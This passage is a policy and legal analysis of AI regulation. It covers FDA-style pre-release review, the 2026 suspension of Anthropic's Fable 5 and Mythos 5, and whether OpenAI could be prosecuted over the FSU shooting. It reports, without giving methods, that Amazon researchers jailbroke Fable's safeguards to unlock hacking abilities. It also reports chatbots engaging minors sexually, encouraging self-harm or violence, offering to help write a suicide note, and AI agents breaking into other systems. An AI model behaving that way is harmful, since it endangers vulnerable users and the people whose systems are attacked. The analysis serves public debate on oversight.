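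Peltzman also relied on sales to show which drugs were useless, assuming that doctors and patients would stop buying a drug that didn't work. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins (1975) challenged this method in a published comment, and the FDA's review of older drugs gives good reason to doubt it. The review covered more than 3,000 products that had reached the market on evidence of safety alone. The agency eventually judged about 1,000 of them ineffective, including many that had sold well for years.

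Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) valued the gain from earlier access at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound on the harm, based on drugs introduced under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, was 56,000 years. But in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

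The most useful result for AI concerns the standard of proof. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the threshold that would do patients the least harm overall. Their approach can be simplified to one line:

expected harm = P(useless) × α × C₁ + P(works) × β × C₂

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial and β the chance that a working one fails. C₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug, mainly side effects, and C₂ is the harm from leaving the disease untreated. Loosening the threshold raises α and lowers β, so the best threshold depends on how bad the disease is. The values of C₁ and C₂ come from data on the burden of disease in the United States.

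The usual threshold sets α at 2.5%. In the working-paper version, the best value for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, was 27.9%. A trial that would detect a working drug 80% of the time at the usual threshold would detect it about 99% of the time at 27.9%, but more than a quarter of useless drugs would also pass. A dying patient might reasonably accept that trade-off. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than 2.5%. Judged by this model, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and too lenient about others.

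### When the harm falls on somebody else

Weighing benefits against risks is different for AI because the people who benefit from a model may not be the people it hurts. A patient can choose to accept a drug's side effects, but a hospital's patients don't get to choose whether to accept the risk that a stranger will use a chatbot to break into its computers. A user's willingness to take a risk is therefore a much weaker reason to approve a model than a patient's willingness is to approve a drug.

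Delay also harms AI users less than patients in one respect, because they can keep using the last model while they wait for a new one, whereas somebody with pancreatic cancer has no good substitute for a new drug. There are exceptions, such as security teams that need the best model to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

Suppose that holding a model back for a month costs each of 100 million users $20 worth of time, or $2 billion in all, and that the disaster reviewers are looking for would cost $500 billion. The delay is worth it if the review lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can currently estimate such a small change, because tests are poor at ruling out rare failures. The example still suggests keeping reviews short and aiming them at the worst dangers, since a review that mostly caught embarrassing answers would not prevent $2 billion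 in harm.

Officials may also feel more pressure to approve AI models than drugs, which is roughly the opposite of the problem Schmidt complained about. AI companies know exactly what a delay costs them, and they can call the President directly. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Trump scrapped a planned 90-day window for testing frontier models after industry leaders argued that it would slow America down relative to China. The June executive order allowed 30 days.

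### Large companies and the cost of compliance

Opponents often say that approval would protect the biggest AI companies from competition, and the history of drug regulation partly supports them. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) compared American drug firms with British ones and found that FDA rules severely reduced research productivity at smaller American firms. Large firms suffered much less, and their sales rose because they faced fewer competitors.

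How far this applies to AI depends on where Congress sets the threshold for review. A $10 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million training run, but it would double the cost of a $10 million model. A high threshold would spare most small developers, but not a start-up that had just raised enough money to cross it. A company with one product can't sell anything while it waits for approval. The FDA waives its application fee for a small company's first drug, and an AI agency could do the same, but the delay would probably hurt the start-up more than the fee.

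Large companies also have an advantage when there is no agency. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its security programme to draft a common standard for rating jailbreaks, and it invited other developers to join. A small company that joins later will be commenting on a draft that others wrote. In a public rulemaking, an agency would at least have to consider the small company's objections.

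### Could the industry capture its regulator?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and have it run for their benefit. A company cares a great deal about a regulatory decision that the public barely notices. Regulators also depend on the industry for information and often for their next job.

In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although its outside advisers had rejected the evidence with no votes in favour. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely agency staff had worked with the drug's maker, Biogen. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

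The aviation case seems closer to AI. The agency there delegated the work partly because it lacked staff and expertise, and an AI agency would also struggle to hire engineers, since AI companies pay them far more. Company fees could fund higher salaries, but the agency would then depend on money from the companies it regulates. Drug company fees already fund about two-thirds of the FDA's human drug programme.

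Weak agencies are a reason to pay reviewers well, publish their findings and restrict their next jobs, but a poor reason to prefer the September accord, under which companies hire their own auditors. A captured agency would presumably approve products quickly for the companies it favors, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that approval would be too slow. Both complaints could be right only if the agency were lenient with established companies and slow with everyone else, and Thomas's findings give reason to fear roughly that outcome.

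### Would China gain?

A developer can keep working on its next model during a pre-release review, so a month's review doesn't put American research a month behind. The company does lose a month of revenue and user feedback, but the delay can also slow competitors who train their models on the answers of American ones. The objection that regulation would delay American research is much stronger against a pause on development, as in the Sanders–Casar bill.

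Since August 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The checks largely concern political content, so they provide little evidence about the cost of testing for dangerous abilities. But Chinese developers have kept advancing under these rules.

Badly designed controls could help China more than review itself would. The June order against Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a lasting rule of that kind would make it very difficult for American companies to attract the foreign talent they rely on. Critics also said the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The three-week suspension was short compared with a gap that Britain's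 AI Security Institute put at four to seven months for hacking ability, but similar delays for every release would add up.

### How the government switched off two models

The June suspension is the best evidence so far of what American officials do when they can stop a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos went only to selected security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both off for everybody but kept its other models available.

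The government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else. David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

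Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested whether other models could produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report, and all eight it tried could, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept very little out of attackers' hands. But Anthropic ran these tests with a great deal of money at stake, and the government has not published its own evidence.

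The order's legal basis was weak. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the military intelligence rule applies to users from specified countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law probably doesn't cover it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

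The Commerce Department restored some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory preclearance.

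The public record doesn't establish whether the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. Some facts suggest it was. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a failed contract negotiation, and the company was suing. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. On the other hand, officials had a real report from a credible company, lifted the controls after a technical fix, and soon pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well. However, OpenAI got a request and a gradual launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using.

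It does show that a president can already stop a frontier model without any approval law, which weakens the argument that Congress would be handing the White House a new power. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval and expects it to bring regulatory capture and political favouritism. Yet in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"* (2026), he judged the improvised system worse in some ways, because under a formal one officials would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* similarly argues that how much discretion officials have matters more than whether a policy counts as regulation.

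Commerce followed no approval statute, so the episode can't show how a formal agency would behave. A drug case is more informative. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription, but Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled the agency. In April 2013 a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and ordered the government to drop the restriction. The statute didn't prevent political interference, but it let a court reverse the decision. The ruling came sixteen months after the decision, which would be a long delay for a company whose model will be obsolete in six.

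### What Congress can still do after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some agencies from the president by putting a commission in charge and letting him fire its members only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving any such reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firings by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 precedent that had allowed these limits on firing.

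The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. It said executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. An agency that licensed AI models would almost certainly do at least one of these things. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency would have no such history to justify the same protection.

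The FDA never had this protection. The president can fire its commissioner at will, and could do the same to the secretary who would run the Sanders–Casar department. The ruling matters more for proposals that draw on other agencies. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) lists commissions that the dissenting justices think have lost their protection. They include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would have supervised the FINRA-style AI watchdog.

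Congress keeps several weaker tools. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, and a statute can require a quorum, or more than a bare majority, before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes for any decision, so the president's party can't act alone. The president could fire the two opposition members, but the remaining three couldn't then decide anything.

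A paralysed commission would block every new model if developers need approval before release, but would let every model through if they may release unless the commission objects. Under either rule, a president could cause the paralysis by firing two commissioners and nominating no replacements. Congress could limit the effect by sending overdue applications to a court or another official, though that would give up some of the protection.

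A more promising option is to separate scientific testing from the approval decision. The Court left room for removal protections at bodies that exercise no executive power, and The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) suggests making some agency judges' decisions purely advisory. Congress could similarly set up a panel, protected from removal, to test models and publish its findings, and leave the decision to an official whom the president can fire. That official could ignore the panel's findings but would have to explain why to a judge. No court has ruled on such a panel for AI.

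The staff may need protection too. Frances Kelsey was a reviewer, not a political appointee, and could hold out against a drug company partly because her superiors didn't remove her. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was exceptionally broad and did not exempt the civil service, although other precedents still protect federal workers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that presidents can sometimes change which jobs the civil service laws cover, according to Just Security.

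Even a well-protected agency wouldn't help much if the White House could bypass it with export controls. The FRONTIER Act's ban on bypassing the agency this way might not have stopped the June order, because the government cited national security.

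## Can a developer be prosecuted today for what its model tells a user?

American prosecutors can charge a company with a crime, including homicide, and they can charge someone who helped a killer as if that person had done the killing. No court seems to have decided whether they can charge a company this way when the help came from its chatbot. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating whether OpenAI shares criminal responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University (FSU), and admits he is unsure. A murder charge would probably fail on the public evidence, because prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI wanted to help the gunman. A charge of killing by extreme carelessness is more plausible, though still hard to prove.

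### The shooting and the chat logs

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University's student union in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, and are seeking the death penalty.

The shooting most likely left two people dead and six injured, five of them by gunfire, though reports differ on the number of injured. That evening the police counted five people wounded by gunfire and one hurt while running away, according to the Tallahassee Police Department's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), so some outlets say five and others six. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a hospital treated six people for gunshots, but that figure probably includes Ikner, whom an officer had shot. FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU shooting report reveals timeline, gunman's actions, his weapons* gives six gunshot victims besides the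 two dead, which doesn't match the police count. Ikner also faces seven counts of attempted murder, but that number needn't match the number of injured, since attempted murder doesn't require that the victim be hurt.

Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence in Ikner's case. Uthmeier says that Ikner asked ChatGPT about guns and ammunition, and about when the campus would be busy. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that the records also include questions about suicide and about how the country would react to a shooting at the university. Many students might ask one of these questions for innocent reasons, but together the questions look much more like a plan, so it matters a great deal whether anyone at OpenAI saw them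 together.

### What Florida has done so far

On 21 April 2026 Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation by his department's Office of Statewide Prosecution. Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as a principal, so the helper is as guilty as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face a charge of being a principal in first-degree murder, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). He was less specific about the company, telling reporters that investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

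The Florida Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. He also asked for the company's public statements about the shooting and for lists of managers and ChatGPT staff on three dates, the last of which was the day it happened. The lists would help investigators decide whom to question. But the published demands don't include the moderation records for Ikner's account, the results of safety tests or executives' emails, where evidence of guilty knowledge is most likely to be. Prosecutors may have asked for those separately.

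OpenAI denies any responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers using information widely available on the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees. In September, WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reported Uthmeier's plan to create a new crime. The plan suggests he has some doubt that existing law is enough.

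WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that Ikner's lawyers asked in October for all the evidence from the state's OpenAI investigation, including anything that bears on his guilt or punishment. The two sides argued about the request at a hearing that seems to have taken place on 1 December. His trial should begin on 8 June 2027.

The request is awkward for the state because Uthmeier's case against ChatGPT gives the defence more to argue when a jury decides whether to sentence Ikner to death. News4JAX (2025) reported that a grand jury concluded that year that Ikner had acted alone. That finding doesn't rule out charges against OpenAI, because the grand jurors relied on camera footage and witness videos of the attack, and an accomplice need not be at the scene.

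Uthmeier's civil suit of 1 June also names Sam Altman as a defendant. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). None of these requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting to happen.

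On 28 September the state asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, not an emergency one (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also target the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person. OpenAI had just paused training on its most capable models, and the state argued in its motion that the company had publicly endorsed the kind of restraint Florida wanted. OpenAI replied that it favoured rules for the whole industry. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

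Much of the evidence in the motion concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. That may help to show that OpenAI struggles to control its models now, but a prosecution over the shooting would depend on what people at OpenAI knew in April 2025, and this evidence can't show that.

### Why ChatGPT can't be the defendant

Uthmeier's comparison between ChatGPT and a person leaves out the hardest part of the case. A human adviser who received Ikner's questions might have realised what he was planning and chosen to help him anyway, and that choice would make the adviser a murderer. A model can't be a defendant, because criminal law applies to people and to organisations, such as companies, that the law treats as people. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether ChatGPT understood anything.

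ChatGPT is also not an employee whose guilt could pass to OpenAI. The *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law that American judges often consult, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. This rule can also help prosecutors, because someone who deliberately built a chatbot to coach murderers could not escape punishment by arguing that a machine gave the advice.

A prosecutor therefore has to look for a guilty person behind the model. A commentary on Mondaq describes the main issue as whether the developer intended the model to help wrongdoers, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored a clear risk. The charge Uthmeier has talked about requires the most serious of these three states of mind.

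### What makes somebody a principal

Florida's statute on principals, section 777.011, applies only if somebody commits or attempts the crime. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the defendant must also have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and have said or done something that was meant to, and did, help or encourage the criminal.

OpenAI's point that the information was public is a weaker argument about the act than it sounds, because even a little help can make someone an accomplice. Suppose a man tells a friend that he is going to rob a shop and asks when it closes. If the friend looks up the closing time to help him, the friend is an accomplice, even though the robber could have found it in seconds. Public availability matters more to the state of mind, because answering an ordinary question is poor evidence that the person answering wanted a robbery.

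Identifying who at OpenAI performed the act is harder. No employee wrote the answers Ikner received. Employees trained the model, decided what it should refuse and approved its release, but they did so earlier and for all users. Prosecutors could call that work assistance, but they would then have to show that the employees who did it intended a crime like this one at the time.

Prosecutors could instead accuse OpenAI of failing to step in. But failing to act is a crime only when the law imposes a duty to act, and Americans generally have no duty to report somebody else's plans. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a civil suit over the shooting, saying it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Capriel (2026) reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*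 that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three such suits, partly on First Amendment grounds, and that one victim's widow argues the amendment does not protect the company.

The principal statute requires fairly little proof of causation. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT, only that its answers did help or encourage the gunman. An answer he ignored would not count. The logs contain Ikner's questions and ChatGPT's answers, so prosecutors could compare those answers with what happened on the day. Ikner could say whether he relied on them, but he can't be made to testify while doing so might incriminate him.

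### How a company gets a guilty mind

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the intent of the people who work for it. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that Congress could make a railroad criminally liable for illegal rebates its managers had given a sugar shipper. Federal courts now generally convict a company if an employee committed the crime as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some states require more for serious crimes, such as proof that a senior manager took part in the crime or tolerated it.

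OpenAI may have no such employee. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, and in nearly all conversations no human reads the answer before the user does. OpenAI says it identified the account it believes was Ikner's only after learning of the shooting, and then gave the information to the police. A lawyer for one victim's family claims the company had already identified him as a potential risk and told nobody, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general probes OpenAI over alleged risks to minors*. This is probably the most important factual dispute in the case, and OpenAI's records should settle it.

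Prosecutors might try to combine what several employees knew and attribute it all to the company. A federal appeals court allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals. The jury could combine one employee's knowledge of the withdrawals with another's knowledge of the reporting rules. Other courts have been wary of the idea, and it would not help Florida much. Suppose an engineer knew ChatGPT's filters missed some violent users and a moderator had seen one troubling message from Ikner. Combining their knowledge would not show that the company intended a killing, because neither employee wanted him to kill anyone.

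OpenAI staff knew much more before a different attack, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company's systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account. Employees were alarmed enough to consider calling the police, but the company decided against it, Michigan Public reports, citing The Wall Street Journal. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 and judged that the messages did not show an "imminent and credible" risk, its threshold for telling the police. Van Rootselaar then opened another account.

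On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of those conversations to be made public, so outsiders may soon be able to judge how clear the warning was. Even if the warning was very clear, a company that shuts a user's account is not obviously trying to help the user. The facts better fit carelessness, which British Columbia alleges in its civil suit.

### Is it enough to know that some users are dangerous?

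Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one in a million of them, about 500 people, is planning a serious attack. The developer can be practically certain that it serves such people without being able to identify any of them. If that knowledge were enough to make it an accomplice, the makers of phones, cars and maps would be accomplices too.

The Supreme Court has dealt with versions of this problem three times since 2014. The cases apply federal law, which Florida's courts don't have to follow when they interpret a Florida statute. But Florida's own requirement of conscious intent is no easier to meet.

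*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) is the only criminal prosecution of the three. Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana deal in which someone fired a gun, and prosecutors charged him with either firing it or helping the person who did. The Court held that a helper must intend the whole crime, including the gun, and must learn about the gun early enough to walk away. By that standard, somebody at OpenAI would have had to know about the planned shooting in time to cut Ikner off. The Court expressly left open a case closer to OpenAI's, in which a gun shop owner sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun will be used.

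In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil suit, the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, alleging that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. All nine justices sided with the companies. They described the companies' relationship with the group as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" and saw no meaningful connection between the services and this particular attack.

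In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), also a civil suit, Mexico accused American gunmakers of supplying dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers who supplied the cartels. A federal law shields gunmakers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that they had aided illegal sales. The Court applied the criminal law of aiding and abetting, which makes the case more useful to OpenAI than an ordinary civil ruling. It ruled unanimously against Mexico, holding that the gunmakers did not take part in the dealers' crimes merely by knowing that some dealers broke the law and doing little about it.

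The Court contrasted the gunmakers with the defendant in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company that sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. The Court had upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. A seller can therefore commit a crime through its ordinary trade, but in that case the company knew which customer was the problem and encouraged him to buy in bulk.

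In *Taamneh*, Twitter hosted what the Islamic State had written, whereas ChatGPT composed answers for Ikner. This difference helps prosecutors because it makes it harder for OpenAI to call itself passive. The Court also said that some goods might be so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. But both points mostly concern what the company did rather than what anyone there knew. ChatGPT tailors its answers to every user automatically, so a tailored answer doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI singled Ikner out or knew he existed.

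On these precedents, general knowledge that some users are dangerous almost certainly isn't enough for a murder charge.

### Solicitation and criminal negligence

Prosecutors could consider other crimes, such as solicitation. In Florida, a person commits solicitation by commanding, encouraging, hiring or requesting somebody to do something specific that would be a crime. The crime itself doesn't have to happen, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot caused it. The charge would fit a case where a chatbot urged a user to attack somebody better than one where it answered questions about guns. But prosecutors would still need a human who intended the encouragement, which is the same obstacle as before.

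Manslaughter is a more promising charge than murder, because in Florida it includes killing through "culpable negligence". The jury instructions define this as consciously following a course of conduct that the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". This requires much more than an ordinary mistake, but the defendant need not have intended a death. Uthmeier's comment about what people at OpenAI "should have done" is much closer to manslaughter than to the murder theory he put forward at the same press conference.

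Companies have been convicted of this kind of crime. In 2020 the power company Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire. Prosecutors charged no executives, and the criminal fine was about $3.5 million.

A case against OpenAI would be harder in two respects. The first is how to apply the word "likely". The chance that ChatGPT's answers contribute to a death is tiny in any single conversation, but across hundreds of millions of users, a death at some point may be very likely. The same is true of a popular car, and nobody considers selling cars manslaughter. Prosecutors would therefore need to show something worse than the scale of the business, probably a serious fault that OpenAI knew about and could have fixed.

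The other difficulty is causation, which has stricter rules here than for a principal. Prosecutors would have to prove that the victims would have lived if OpenAI had behaved properly. They would also have to persuade a court that another person's deliberate decision to kill didn't break the causal link between the company's conduct and the deaths.

Another person's crime doesn't always break the chain of causation. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son killed four students at Oxford High School. The parents had bought him the gun, and on the morning of the attack the school had shown them a violent drawing he had made. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it had no such warning about Ikner.

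### What prosecutors would need to find

A murder charge would require investigators to find an employee who had seen Ikner's conversations, understood what he was planning and wanted ChatGPT to keep helping him. It is hard to imagine why anyone would have wanted that.

A manslaughter charge could rest on more ordinary documents, provided they date from before the shooting. The most damaging would be:

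- an alert about Ikner's account that somebody read and dismissed;
- test results showing that ChatGPT regularly helped users who had revealed violent plans, with a record of which managers saw them;
- a workable fix that a manager rejected because it would cost money or drive users away;
- instructions to staff not to look into flagged conversations.

Instructions like the last would matter because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Ignorance is deliberate only if the defendant believed that a fact was very probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. Merely having too few moderators wouldn't count.

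The Mondaq commentary compares the search to a recent civil case in New Mexico, in which a jury found Meta liable for harm to children. The evidence in that case was that Meta had received repeated warnings about specific failures and kept using the designs that caused them. Prosecutors in Florida seem to be looking for similar evidence, although they would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

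Florida's complaint alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If true, this would identify a senior person whose knowledge could be attributed to the company. The complaint also lists other violent incidents involving ChatGPT, but most of them happened or came to light after the FSU shooting in April 2025. The useful exception is Matthew Livelsberger, who consulted ChatGPT before blowing up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. The police announced this within a week, so OpenAI knew more than three months before the FSU shooting that an attacker had used its product, but one such case is weak evidence that another attack was likely.

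A judge may exclude even strong internal documents from a trial. In 1980 Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto, a small car with a vulnerable fuel tank. The prosecutors had Ford's internal papers on the tank's weaknesses and the cost of fixing them, but the judge excluded most of them because they concerned earlier model years, and the jury acquitted. OpenAI updates its models far more often than Ford changed the Pinto. Florida would need evidence about the version of ChatGPT that Ikner used, or a good argument that an earlier version had the same fault.

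## What new crimes have been proposed, and who would be charged?

To convict OpenAI of murder under existing law, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company wanted to help the gunman. Legislators can avoid this requirement by creating a new crime with a mental element that is easier to prove. Members of Congress, Florida's attorney general and Tennessee legislators have proposed such crimes since October 2025, but none of the proposals has become law.

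| | Forbidden conduct | Mental state | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, as amended in committee | Offering a chatbot that sexually engages minors or pushes them to suicide, self-harm or violence | Knowledge or recklessness | Whoever makes the chatbot publicly available | $250,000 fine per offence | On the Senate calendar |
| Florida plan | Involvement of a company's AI product in a crime | Not announced | Companies that own, control or distribute the product | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension in Florida | No bill text |
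| Tennessee SB 1493, original | Training AI to encourage suicide or homicide, or to give emotional support | Knowledge | Any person or organisation that trains it | 60 years in prison | Became a study |
| Tennessee SB 1815, original AI clause | Letting a suicidal user reach an AI system that encourages suicide | Negligence | The system's owner | 12 years in prison | Removed before passage |

### The GUARD Act after committee

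The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text of the GUARD Act before sending it to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. The new version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would create two crimes. A company would commit the first by making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or gives them erotic depictions of it. The second would apply to a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out homicide or imminent violence.

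The committee's version is narrower than the bill Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced. It no longer covers a chatbot that merely poses a risk of soliciting minors into sexual conduct. As introduced, the offence on suicide and violence protected users of any age and covered chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" those acts. The committee also dropped the words "design" and "develop", so the bill would probably not cover a developer that only sells its model to other businesses. The company that offers the finished chatbot would face charges instead. But the committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence.

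Known cases show how much the wording matters. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. Juliana Montoya of Colorado was 13 when Character.AI chatbots drew her into sexual conversations that she had at first asked them to stop. She died by suicide in 2023, and the company later settled with her family. Her case closely resembles the first crime, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the company knew. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in 2025, after ChatGPT had offered to help write his suicide note. A court might decide that this assisted him but did not "solicit" or "induce" anything. The new text wouldn't apply to Jonathan Gavalas, whose family alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence, because he was 36. It also wouldn't cover the Florida State University shooting,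 where the accused was 20.

The mental-state requirement is also hard to apply to rare failures that a company knows about. Suppose a company runs 100,000 simulated conversations with distressed teenagers and finds 20 in which its chatbot urges self-harm. It fixes what it can, gets the number down to two, and releases the chatbot. On a literal reading of the bill, the company knows that its chatbot sometimes solicits minors to hurt themselves. A judge would probably look for a way to acquit, perhaps by reading the offence as covering only what a chatbot does regularly, but the bill sets no threshold. The simplest fix would be to add a defence for companies that met a recognised testing standard, which the bill lacks.

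Neither crime carries a prison term, so federal law would class both as infractions, the lowest grade of crime. The offence consists of making the chatbot available, so a court might count one offence per chatbot, however many children it harmed. A $250,000 fine would mean very little to a large AI company, but another statute lets judges fine an offender up to twice its gain from the crime. That could be far more if they counted most of a chatbot's revenue as gain.

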